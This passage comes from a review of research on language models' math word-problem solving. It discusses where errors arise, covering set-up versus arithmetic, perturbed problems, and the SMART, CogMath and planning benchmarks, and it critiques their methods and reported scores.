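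All of this evidence comes from one- and two-step problems with numbers up to 50. Llama-3 8B got only 16.5% of the two-step problems right, so the two-step evidence comes from the Qwen models alone. The evidence also concerns answers given without written steps, which isn't how people usually use language models.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, extend the work to longer problems, chain of thought and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They divide formulation into three stages: stripping away the story, planning the operations and putting the numbers into the plan. Calculation is the fourth stage. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the first three stages end at about layers 22, 36 and 40.

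Qu and Gomes tested the planning stage with pairs of problems that were alike except that one needed an extra operation. They gave the model the longer problem with a worked solution that left out the extra step, then checked whether it would stop there and announce an answer. Normally it tended to continue. Copying in activations from the shorter problem, known as patching, had an effect of only 0.08 at layer 30 but 0.88 at layer 36. By layer 36 the activations seem to contain a plan, and the model treats the solution as finished if it matches that plan. Qu and Gomes couldn't read the plan directly, because the same solution can be planned in many equivalent ways, so the evidence for this stage rests on patching.

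### Why altered problems cause more errors

The distinction between set-up and calculation matters for a dispute about how models handle altered versions of familiar problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. The team suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

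Cheng and colleagues reply that the drops may come mainly from arithmetic errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They chose numbers in a range similar to the originals' and argued that the models' arithmetic was still accurate in that range.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the original open models and found that the numbers in the altered problems were in fact larger overall. Only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the altered problems. For four of those eight, the drop was no longer significant once they accounted for the size of the numbers. When the models wrote a short program for a computer to run, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on any of the eight.

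The reasons for failure varied among the eight models. The drop in accuracy for Microsoft's phi-2 disappeared when it could write code, which points to weak arithmetic. Google's gemma-2b showed no drop when it first had to list the given quantities, so it may have had trouble keeping track of what each number referred to. For two others, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns, as Mirzadeh's team had proposed.

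A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since a fall of two or three points would be hard to detect with only 100 original questions. Even so, the results are weak evidence for a general claim that language models can't reason.

Some evidence also comes from training. In *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models* (2025), a small model's performance on the GSM-Symbolic problems dropped by 44.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 25.9% when the training data also included arithmetic exercises. At least part of the drop was therefore due to calculation.

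#### Sorting the errors

A more direct approach is to check where each wrong solution failed. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o translate each incorrect solution into a program that follows the same steps, then ran the program. If it gave the right answer, the model's logic was sound and the error lay in the arithmetic or in copying a number. Otherwise, the logic was at fault. In a manual check of 200 solutions, this method had classified 197 correctly.

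They applied it to 100 GSM8K problems with new numbers, starting with numbers of the same length as the originals and going up to numbers in the millions. These are the error rates for five of the ten models, as percentages of all answers:

| Model | Same-length numbers: logic | Same-length numbers: arithmetic or copying | Numbers in the millions: logic | Numbers in the millions: arithmetic or copying |
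|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 3.6 | 38.5 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 1.9 | 19.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 0.5 | 17.3 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

With numbers of ordinary size, nearly all the errors are in the logic. These models were writing out their steps, and chain of thought had already removed most of the calculation errors, so most of the remaining errors were in the set-up. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that calculation is the main obstacle for models that answer immediately. The models in the GSM-Symbolic experiment also wrote out their steps, so that finding can't explain the GSM-Symbolic drops on its own.

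However, most of these logical errors were already present with the original numbers. GPT-4o's logical error rate was 4% on the original problems and 5.1% with new numbers of the same length, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 17% to 14.5%. Gemma 2 2B had the largest rise, from 18% to 24.3%, and Shrestha and colleagues think the model may have seen the original problems in training.

Very large numbers caused more logical errors as well as more arithmetic errors, even though the problems needed the same steps. An analysis that attributes every effect of number size to arithmetic will therefore miss some failures of reasoning. The small models could still find the right method. When four of them got 48 attempts at each problem, they produced sound logic at least once about as often with numbers in the millions as with small numbers.

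The team also took sums that the models had got wrong inside a word problem and posed each one again on its own. The models got many of them right. Any change of wording might have fixed some of these answers, but the result suggests that arithmetic-only tests may overstate how well a model calculates in the middle of a problem.

#### Irrelevant information

Accuracy fell most, by up to 65%, when Mirzadeh and colleagues added clauses that sound relevant but aren't. Arithmetic can't explain these drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama-3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Their arithmetic is correct, but they shouldn't have subtracted the small kiwis, which still count toward the total.

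Qu and Gomes traced this failure to the planning stage. They paired each problem that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong with a version in which the same number appeared in a harmless sentence, then copied activations from the harmless version into the original. Up to layer 22, this fully corrected the model's answer. By layer 36 it had almost no effect, which suggests that a plan using the irrelevant number was already fixed.

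They then identified 297 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that responded to the irrelevant clause during planning. Switching off all 297 cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on ordinary problems the model had previously solved. Two people labelled a sample of the new failures without knowing which heads were off. In 91% of the sampled failures, the model had read the problem correctly but chosen the wrong operations. When 297 random heads were switched off instead, accuracy was 98%, and only 10% of the failures were of this kind.

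Doubling the output of the 134 heads that resist the irrelevant clause corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%. But doubling the heads that promote the clause also corrected 33%, so their roles can't be as simple as those labels suggest.

Hou and colleagues saw the same division in their test results, where irrelevant text hurt reasoning most and changed numbers hurt arithmetic most. However, when *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added distracting text to the same 100 GSM8K problems, only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed.

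### Calculators and reasoning models

If arithmetic were still the main problem, giving a model a calculator should make it less sensitive to changed numbers. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the altered versions with chain of thought, from 97.2% to 95.5% when the model wrote a program instead, and from 96.4% to 95.0% when it wrote and ran code one step at a time. The differences between the methods weren't significant, and there was no sign that code helped.

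At this level of accuracy, a calculator has few errors left to correct, and it will still evaluate an expression that was set up wrongly. In one problem, a man writes each of three pen pals two five-page letters a week at six minutes a page, which takes him three hours. The version of Haiku that ran code step by step answered six hours on all eight attempts at the original problem, apparently because it also counted the letters he received.

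Calculation can become a problem again when the mathematics gets harder. *ASyMOB* (2025) tests university-level symbolic mathematics with no story to interpret. Models often did worse when a problem contained extra numbers than when it contained extra symbols, even though a model could in principle replace the numbers with letters, solve the problem and put the numbers back. Planning also gets harder. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A fine-tuned model without tools often miscalculated with both three and four numbers, but it made planning errors much more often with four.

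Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Abstract to Contextual* that formulation is the main weakness of reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They rewrote competition problems as stories in two versions. One states the conditions directly, and the other leaves the solver to deduce some of them. GPT-5's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems was 90.0% in their original form, 80.0% as stories with the conditions stated and 66.7% as stories with some conditions hidden. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 73.3% and then 53.3%. Each set has only 30 problems, so a difference of ten percentage points is three problems.

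GPT-5 then classified the errors of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, and attributed about 80% of them to formulation. Cao and colleagues contrast this with the GSM8K result and argue that formulation becomes a serious obstacle once the story is complicated enough. But they included only problems that the same model had solved in the original form. This removed most problems whose mathematics was too hard for the model, so most of the remaining errors were bound to be formulation errors.

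Flaws in the stories may also cause some of these errors. In one AIME problem, three whole numbers must each be no larger than 729. In the story version with hidden conditions, the numbers are the step counts of three drones, which "must remain below a certain threshold", and the solver has to deduce that the threshold is 729. Taken literally, "below" excludes 729 itself, which changes the answer.

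In a separate test in the same paper, formulation played a smaller role. The models had to strip away the story and state the underlying problem without solving it. GPT-5 did this correctly 81.4% of the time on average, and 73.3% of the time on the AIME 2025 stories. It solved 79.2% of the AIME 2025 problems that it had stated correctly. Out of 100 AIME 2025 stories, it would therefore state about 73 correctly and solve about 58 of those. Its overall accuracy was also about 73%, so it must have solved about 15 of the 27 that it had stated wrongly. Of its roughly 27 failures, about 15 followed a correct statement of the problem and about 12 followed a wrong one.

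Formulation also covers less of the solution in the drone problem than in the problem about Weng's pay. The expression 12 × (50/60) contains the whole method for finding Weng's pay, leaving only the arithmetic. A model that correctly restates the drone story as a question about cubes and powers of 3 still has to find a way to count the possible triples, and neither a formulation test nor an arithmetic test measures whether it can.

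## Separate tests for understanding, reasoning, arithmetic and correction

Cheng and colleagues' method scores a model separately on setting up a problem and on calculating. SMART, the benchmark that Hou and colleagues built around Pólya's four stages, produces four scores. Its combined measure, the All-Pass Score, is the share of problems on which a model passes all four tests.

### Turning one problem into four tests

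Hou and colleagues took 2,000 seed problems from seven existing datasets, ranging from simple word problems to the 2024 AIME. They kept only problems that take at least two steps, have a single numerical answer, and can be written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for stating constraints to a solver program. The last requirement ruled out problems about greatest common divisors, for example. Each seed problem has four tests, so the benchmark has 10,000 questions, including the originals.

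In one seed problem, Aimeville has 900 residents. Everyone has candy hearts, 195 people have a diamond ring, 367 have golf clubs and 562 have a garden spade. Of the four items, 437 people have exactly two and 234 have exactly three. The task is to find how many people have all four. The problem also mentions a statue of a rabbit wearing sunglasses.

Every resident has candy hearts, so a resident with exactly two of the four items has exactly one of the other three. Counting only rings, clubs and spades gives 195 + 367 + 562 = 437 + 2 × 234 + 3n, where n is the number of residents with all four items, so n is 73.

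The four tests for this problem work as follows:

1. In the understanding test, the model fills in a template with the scenario, the goal, the known and unknown quantities, the relationships between them, and any irrelevant information, such as the statue. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 each compare the result with a reference template and rate the similarity from 1 to 100. The score is the average of the two ratings.
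2. In the reasoning test, the model writes an SMT-LIB program containing an equation like the one above. A solver called Z3 runs the program, and the model passes if the output is 73.
3. In the arithmetic test, the model sees only notation: r = 195, c = 367, s = 562, and so on, with the equation already set up. It has to give the missing number.
4. In the correction test, the model sees a worked solution that contains a planted error. Here, one line has 548 where it should have 448. The model has to name the type of error and, if it gets that right, rewrite the solution. It passes if the rewritten solution ends in 73.

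The six types of planted error are a changed number, a changed operator, a deleted sentence, a duplicated sentence, two swapped sentences, and a sentence inserted from another problem's solution.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reference templates and the notation for the arithmetic test. People checked a random tenth of this material and found no mistakes in the final version. A problem counts towards the All-Pass Score only if the model gets an understanding rating of at least 90 and passes the other three tests.

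### Results for 22 models

Hou and colleagues tested 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. These are the scores of nine of them. "Detection" means naming the planted error, and "correction" means naming it and then reaching the right answer.

| Model | Final answer | Understanding | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Detection | Correction | All-Pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 91.44 | 95.02 | 89.12 | 98.45 | 78.62 | 71.51 | 64.87 |
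| GPT-5 | 94.45 | 95.18 | 93.40 | 98.52 | 71.65 | 66.85 | 61.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.53 | 94.85 | 74.18 | 98.11 | 66.35 | 57.43 | 57.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.92 | 94.92 | 93.61 | 98.15 | 69.80 | 62.50 | 57.14 |
| o4-mini | 93.75 | 95.25 | 90.72 | 98.25 | 64.61 | 55.05 | 56.23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.43 | 95.12 | 65.25 | 98.35 | 71.10 | 68.65 | 45.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.31 | 95.30 | 73.29 | 45.71 | 63.80 | 59.90 | 31.74 |
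| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.05 | 95.86 | 62.53 | 35.55 | 35.75 | 33.85 | 13.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.15 | 88.58 | 9.05 | 62.15 | 8.80 | 3.30 | 2.74 |

Across the 22 models, understanding scores ranged from 89 to 96, reasoning scores from 9 to 94, and detection scores from 9 to 79. o3 had the highest All-Pass Score, 64.87%, well below its final-answer accuracy of 91.44%. Hou and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models often lack a particular ability even when their final answers are right.

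Some models, such as o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have almost the same final-answer accuracy but differ in reasoning, where o4-mini scored 90.72% and Claude 74.18%. Someone choosing between them on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

Claude nevertheless has the slightly higher All-Pass Score, because the correction test affects the score more than any other test. o3 failed the correction test on 28.49% of the problems and missed an All-Pass on 35.13%, so about four fifths of its misses included a failed correction. The meaning of the All-Pass Score therefore depends largely on what the correction test measures.

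### What each test measures

#### Understanding

The understanding scores differ little between models. All but one lie between 93.14 and 95.86, and Qwen2.5-72B scored highest, though it solved fewer of the original problems than any other model. Each score is an average similarity rating, so a 95 doesn't mean that a model understood 95% of the problems. In the Aimeville problem, the reference template lists the fact that everyone owns candy hearts, but not what follows from it. A model could therefore fill in the template correctly without seeing how to use any of the facts.

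Scores were lower on a stricter test by Cao and colleagues. GPT-5 correctly restated 81.4% of the stories, though those problems were harder than most of SMART's.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reference templates and was also one of the two judges, so the test might favour models that phrase things as GPT-4.1 does. Hou and colleagues replaced it as a judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recomputed seven models' scores, none of which moved by more than 0.12 points. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 was not a biased judge, but the references stayed the same, so it doesn't show whether they favour some models.

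#### Reasoning

A model can fail the reasoning test because it can't find a method, or because it can't express the method in SMT-LIB. The second cause is common among weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.15% of the original problems but wrote a correct program for only 9.05%. For Mistral Small 3.1, the figures were 77.55% and 28.96%.

Hou and colleagues anticipated this objection. They gave five models a correct written solution to each problem and asked them to translate it into SMT-LIB. Each model succeeded more than 92% of the time, so they concluded that the difficulty lies in finding the reasoning, not in the formal language.

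The experiment shows that these five models know the syntax, but translating a finished solution, whose steps are already in order, is easier than stating a problem formally from scratch. The experiment also included none of the weakest models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results also suggest that the format matters. On 22.95% of the problems, it gave the right final answer but failed to write a correct program, compared with 4.20% for o4-mini. If the format had no effect, about a quarter of Claude's correct answers would have to be false positives, which seems too many for problems at this level.

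Part of the explanation may be that the instructions ask for the program alone and forbid comments, so a model that replies immediately has to formalise the problem in one go. The eight highest reasoning scores, from 85.20% to 93.61%, all belong to reasoning models, which can work through the problem before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also has a reasoning mode, but Hou and colleagues don't report whether they turned it on.

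#### Arithmetic

GPT-4.1 got only 45.71% of the bare calculations right, while Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, got 96.45%. It's hard to believe that Phi-4 is so much better at arithmetic. The scores also fall into two groups, with fourteen models above 94%, eight below 63%, and none in between.

The prompt probably caused this split. Its instructions are to "provide the final answer which is enclosed in []", to include no formulas, and to be concise. A model that follows them literally has to do the whole calculation without writing out any steps. Cheng and colleagues found that written steps added an average of 58.7 percentage points on this sort of task. The test is easy for a model that ignores the instructions or has already worked out the answer in a separate chain of thought.

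Two other results fit this explanation. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, solved more of the original problems than of the bare calculations, even though the bare calculations are the same problems with the set-up already done. The models may also have memorised answers to some of the originals. For 31.65% of the problems, GPT-4.1 wrote a correct program but gave a wrong final answer to the original question, so it probably made its mistakes on those problems in the calculation.

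The low final-answer scores may have the same cause. GPT-4o solved only 57.65% of SMART's original problems, but Shrestha and colleagues found that it made errors on about 5% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps. Some of SMART's problems are harder than GSM8K's, but many are easier. The appendix doesn't include the prompt for the original problems, so it's unclear whether that prompt also discouraged written steps. When another prompt made Qwen2.5-72B write out its calculations and recheck one of them, its final-answer accuracy rose by 11.77 points.

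Hou and colleagues attribute the large accuracy gap between GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to GPT-4.1's weaker reasoning and arithmetic. A simpler possible explanation is that only o4-mini had room to write out intermediate steps before answering.

#### Correction

The first half of the correction test is a classification task. The prompt states that the solution contains one of six types of error, so the model never has to decide whether there is an error. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.80%, below the 17% or so expected from random guessing, probably because it often failed to name exactly one type.

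Some of the planted errors also barely count as errors. Duplicating a sentence doesn't affect the argument, and a reader can often fill in a deleted step. A model that overlooks such changes may still be good at finding mistakes that matter.

The second half of the test has a different weakness. A program checks only the final answer, so a model could often pass by copying the last line of the flawed solution. In the Aimeville solution, the line after the planted 548 goes back to using 448 and reaches 73 as before. In the examples that Hou and colleagues give for all six types, the flawed solution still ends in the right answer.

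It is therefore surprising that some models did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92.61% of the original problems, but when it had correctly named the planted error, it reached the right final answer only 50.19% of the time. The program extracts the answer by fixed rules, so formatting may have caused some of these failures.

#### Differences between the tests

Hou and colleagues gave the models three worked examples of each test. Without the examples, GPT-4.1's correction score fell from 59.90% to 37.05%, and its reasoning score fell from 73.29% to 59.52%. Three examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so these scores must partly reflect its familiarity with an unusual task. o4-mini depended less on the examples, losing about four points on correction and five on reasoning without them.

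To show that the tests measure different abilities, the team compared the tests' rankings of the 22 models using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.06 between understanding and arithmetic, and 0.60 to 0.67 for each pair among reasoning, arithmetic and correction.

The 0.06 correlation is weak evidence of separate abilities. When 21 of 22 models have nearly the same understanding score, their order is down to chance and won't correlate with anything. The moderate correlations are more informative, but a test's format can also change a model's rank. Qwen2.5-72B came last on arithmetic, where the prompt probably mattered most.

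### All-Pass Scores that are too high

Six models have an All-Pass Score higher than their correction score, which should be impossible by definition because every All-Pass requires a successful correction.

| Model | Correction | All-Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.85 | 38.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.80 | 56.25 |
| o4-mini | 55.05 | 56.23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29.04 | 29.54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.43 | 57.91 |
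| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.89 | 44.11 |

Hou and colleagues don't mention the discrepancy. The excess is never more than 2.84 points, but the underlying mistake could be larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct programs for only 74.18% of the problems. It could get an All-Pass Score of even 57.43% only if it had written a correct program for every problem it corrected.

The scores may come from different runs or different sets of problems. A share of 2,000 problems is always a multiple of 0.05%, and neither 57.91% nor 64.87% is one. GPT-4.1's final-answer accuracy is 59.31% in the main results but 54.60% when calculated from the paper's breakdown of which tests it passed together. Alternatively, the All-Pass calculation may have used a looser rule for the rewritten solution, since each of the six models' All-Pass Scores is below its detection score.

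o3's 64.87% doesn't conflict with its other scores. But until someone recalculates the All-Pass Scores, differences of a few points between models aren't worth interpreting.

### Changing the problems

In a further experiment, Hou and colleagues altered the problems and their tests by adding irrelevant information, adding an extra operation, or changing the numbers. The table shows how many points GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost.

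| Change | Model | Final answer | Understanding | Reasoning | Arithmetic | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant information | GPT-4.1 | 18.08 | 6.89 | 26.75 | 6.31 | 14.23 |
| Irrelevant information | Claude 3.7 | 5.93 | 5.22 | 8.37 | 6.29 | 9.58 |
| Extra operation | GPT-4.1 | 30.86 | 4.09 | 15.76 | 25.07 | 11.78 |
| Extra operation | Claude 3.7 | 17.32 | 2.75 | 19.80 | 24.39 | 6.65 |
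| New numbers | GPT-4.1 | 34.50 | 2.58 | 20.48 | 27.37 | 8.04 |
| New numbers | Claude 3.7 | 30.79 | 1.92 | 15.26 | 39.82 | 4.58 |

New numbers and extra operations hurt arithmetic most in both GPT-4.1 and Claude. Irrelevant information hurt reasoning most in GPT-4.1, but it lowered Claude's correction score slightly more than its reasoning score. Hou and colleagues nevertheless say that it hurt reasoning most in both models.

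In SMART, Claude's arithmetic score dropped from 98.11% to 58.29% when the numbers changed. In Kutakh's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 points on altered problems when it wrote out its steps. SMART's new numbers may have been much harder, or asking for only the final answer may have mattered more once the numbers were harder.

In a separate test of difficulty, one question asks for the sum of −732,716,160, 2,330,874.42 and −340,169,802. GPT-4.1 correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions with nine-digit numbers, while o4-mini still did well. As the number of steps in a problem rose past six, the reasoning scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 90% to below 60%, but those of the other three models tested stayed above 80%. When a solution contained four or more types of planted error, none of the five models could reliably find them all.

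### Nine questions about one problem

*CogMath* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides problem solving into three stages and asks up to nine extra questions about each problem. One of the problems is to work out how much money Ali has after Leila adds half of her $100 to his $21. The answer is $71.

| Stage | Extra question | Example | Reply needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Paraphrase | Jacob had $21, and Emily shared half of her $100 | 71 |
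| Comprehension | Scrambled words | "$21 Ali had half of $100 him Leila her gave" | Anything except 71 |
| Comprehension | Missing condition | Ali had some money, and Leila gave him half of hers | Anything except 71 |
| Comprehension | Irrelevant condition | Ali had counted his money twice beforehand | 71 |
| Solving | Same method, new story | A similar problem about comic books | The new answer |
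| Solving | New numbers | Ali had $30, and Leila had $120 | 90 |
| Solving | Redefined term | "Half" now means one-third | About 54.33 |
| Summarization | Intermediate step | Explain one step of the solution | A correct explanation |
| Summarization | Backward reasoning | Ali now has $71, so how much did Leila have? | 100 |

GPT-4 wrote most of the questions. A second copy checked them and sent back inadequate ones for rewriting, and a third wrote reference answers where needed. If ten attempts failed to produce a suitable question, the team omitted it for that problem. A model has mastered a problem only if it passes all the remaining questions.

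Liu and colleagues tested seven models on GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, and 6,353 questions collected from Chinese exercise books. GPT-4 solved 95.4% of the GSM8K problems but mastered 67.1%. On MATH, it solved 75.8% and mastered 39.3%. They conclude that final-answer accuracy overestimates the models' ability by 30–40%.

This figure is in percentage points, and the actual range is wider. Llama 2 13B dropped by only 9.8 points on MATH because it had solved 10.6% of the problems to begin with. DeepSeek-V2.5 dropped by 51.3 points on the exercise-book questions. Liu and colleagues state that none of the models had trained on those questions and argue that memorised test questions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

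Part of the drop comes from asking so many questions. A model that passes each of nine questions 95% of the time, independently, will pass all nine only 63% of the time. A fair comparison would be to ask the original question nine times and count the problems that the model gets right every time, but Liu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Faulty questions also account for some of the drop. Five annotators checked samples of 500 problems. Depending on the type, they approved between 95.0% and 99.2% of the questions, and between 95.2% and 98.6% of the reference answers that GPT-4 had written. Each rate is high, but the product of all twelve rates is 71%, so if the faults were independent, about 29% of the problems would have at least one bad question or answer. The effect on scores is probably smaller, because a model can still answer a badly written question correctly and because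 several faults may fall on the same problem.

Faulty reference answers may matter more on harder problems. DeepSeek-R1, which the team tested later, solved 98.2% of the MATH problems but mastered only 44.8%. The older DeepSeek-V2.5 had solved 74.7% and mastered 36.8%, so the gap was wider for the stronger model. Liu and colleagues take R1's result as further evidence of overestimation. But GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to the altered problems, and it had solved only about three quarters of the original ones. It had the original answers to work from, but a stronger model's correct answers could still be marked wrong, as happened to GPT-6 Astra at first in *TheoPhysEval*.

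The rule for unsolvable questions is also odd, because a model passes if it gives any reply except the original answer, so a wrong guess counts as recognising that the problem can't be solved. On the scrambled MATH problems, GPT-3.5 passed 66.6% of the time and GPT-4 58.9%. Liu and colleagues suspect that stronger models have seen so many solvable problems in training that they turn unsolvable ones back into solvable ones. But the scrambling keeps words within their own clauses, so most people could still work out that Ali has $71, and a model that does the same fails the test.

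The missing-condition question is better evidence of memorization. The example omits both amounts, so a model that answers 71 has almost certainly remembered the original problem.

CogMath's figures contain an unexplained discrepancy. GPT-4 passed the comprehension stage on 85.1% of GSM8K problems, but passed the scrambled question in that stage on only 69.2%. If passing a stage means passing all its questions, the stage score can't be higher than the score on any one of them. Omitted questions can't explain the difference, because a simple rule produced the scrambled questions and none of them needed approval.

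### When a failed extra question casts doubt on a correct answer

Both teams treat a failure on an extra question as a reason to doubt the original success. But if the extra question requires something that the original didn't, the model may have failed for that reason alone.

Paraphrasing a problem doesn't change the calculation it requires. If a model correctly answers $71 when the problem is about Ali but answers $50 when a paraphrase is about Jacob, its first answer was at least partly luck or recall. Adding an irrelevant sentence is a similar test because it also leaves the calculation unchanged. New numbers require a new calculation, so one failure might be only a slip, but repeated failures would suggest that the model never had a general method.

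Other questions require skills that the original problem doesn't. A model that answers $71 when told that "half" means one-third has ignored an instruction, but it may still understand halves. A student could solve the Aimeville problem with pencil and paper and fail the SMT-LIB test completely, and that failure wouldn't show that the student hadn't solved the problem. Both teams justify their tests by how people solve problems, but neither gave the tests to people who had solved the original problems.

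GPT-4 solved 95.4% of the original GSM8K problems, but its pass rate depended heavily on how the problems were changed. It was 94.6% with an irrelevant condition, 93.0% with a new story, 92.1% with new numbers and 88.6% with a paraphrase. It fell much further on questions that added a requirement or used the odd marking rule, to 79.2% with a redefined term, 69.2% with scrambled words and 65.7% with a missing condition.

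On MATH, the same model's pass rate fell from 75.8% on the original problems to 73.7% on paraphrased versions and 63.2% on versions with new numbers. The larger drop, with new numbers, suggests that the model solved some of the original problems without a general method, though errors in GPT-4's reference answers could account for part of the drop.

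## Testing planning and self-checking

Planning and self-checking are harder to test separately than arithmetic, where a calculation such as 12 × (50/60) has only one correct value. Most tasks have several valid plans, so a plan that differs from the reference may still work. Self-checking, which means finding and repairing errors in a solution, often can't be detected from the answer. If one model answers 24 to the Caroline problem without checking, and another checks its working, finds no errors and also answers 24, both get the same final-answer score.

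Researchers ask models to write plans that nobody carries out, or to look for errors in finished solutions. A planning test needs a fair way to grade unfamiliar plans, and a checking test needs errors like the ones models make.

### Scoring a plan without carrying it out

In *StepBench* (2026), Rahmani, Wu and colleagues used 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides. One of them explains how to make cake flour: measure a cup of all-purpose flour, take out two tablespoons, replace them with cornstarch, and sift the mixture five times. Each procedure gives five tests:

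- choose the last step from four options
- choose a missing step from four options
- find the one step that comes from a different procedure
- put the shuffled steps in order
- write the next step

The models also wrote a full plan from the goal alone. A program marks the multiple-choice, wrong-step and ordering tests against the original procedure. When the models write steps or plans, a small language model checks them for critical failures, which are errors that defeat the goal or make the instructions unusable. Llama 3.1 8B's plan for cake flour failed because it repeated the sifting step and left out the cornstarch. A plan for checking a Linux computer's uptime passed because its command, though slightly different from the reference, still gives the answer.

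These are the scores of six of the twelve models, in percent:

| Model | Last step | Missing step | Wrong step | Order | Next step | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 75.7 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 78.2 | 71.1 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A | 65.5 | 59.1 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 70.7 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 53.9 | 24.9 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
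| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 42.4 | 28.2 | 49.9 | 35.2 | 68.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.4 | 28.2 | 49.7 | 38.0 | 64.1 | 11.2 |

Command A and Qwen3 14B wrote valid plans about equally often, but Qwen3 14B was no better than chance at finding a missing step. The full-plan score alone would not show this difference.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote valid plans 92.1% of the time but put given steps in the reference order only 63.0% of the time. Writing a plan requires both inventing and ordering steps, so the model can hardly be worse at ordering alone, and much of the gap must come from the marking. The ordering test accepts only the reference order, although Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a different order can be valid. GPT-5.6-Sol matched the reference 86.8% of the time on two-step procedures, where chance is 50%, and 33.1% of the time on procedures with nine or more steps. The references also have faults,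 since human reviewers approved only 81.5% of a sample of 200.

The full-plan test is more flexible, but its scores depend on the judge's accuracy. In a sample of 200 plans, the judge passed about 20% of those that people failed and failed about 15% of those that people passed. At those rates a perfect planner would score about 85%, yet GPT-5.6-Sol scored 92.1%. The judge's error rates must therefore differ for strong models' plans, so the sample can't be used to correct the scores.

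Models that did well on the five tests also tended to write valid plans. Across 14 model configurations, the rank correlation between test score and full-plan score ranged from 0.85 for finding a missing step to 0.96 for ordering steps. These correlations are across models, so they don't show that a model which orders the steps of a recipe correctly will also write a good plan for it. There are also exceptions, such as Qwen3 4B and its Instruct version, which had similar scores on most of the tests but very different full-plan scores. Unreadable output counted as a failure, so formatting may explain part of the difference.

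On 214 procedures published in 2026, scores on the multiple-choice and wrong-step tests hardly changed, but full-plan scores fell by an average of 16.2 points. The models may have memorized some of the older procedures, or the newer ones may be harder to plan.

### Plans for agents that use tools

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twelve models plan the use of software tools, using 4,209 cases. In holistic planning, the model writes the whole plan, including every tool call, before any tool runs. In step-wise planning, it sees the actions and results so far and chooses the next one to three actions. Other cases include irrelevant tools, a tool that fails, or an impossible task.

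A language model marks each plan as correct or incorrect, scores it from 0 to 1, and labels six types of error, such as misunderstanding the goal, breaking a constraint or inventing a result. A plan can differ from the reference without penalty if it is feasible and meets the constraints.

GPT-5 got 74.5% of whole plans right, Gemini 3 Pro 71.3% and GPT-4o 19.5%. Every model did better at step-wise planning, where GPT-5 scored 77.4% and GPT-4o 57.6%. Part of this difference is expected, because a step-wise planner makes fewer decisions and has the results of earlier ones. Adding irrelevant tools lowered GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4% on a set of whole plans, but only from 85.3% to 78.7% on step-wise ones.

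The impossible tasks test whether a model declines to plan when it should. GPT-5 declined 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those with missing information. When the task needed a tool that wasn't available, GPT-5 declined 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%.

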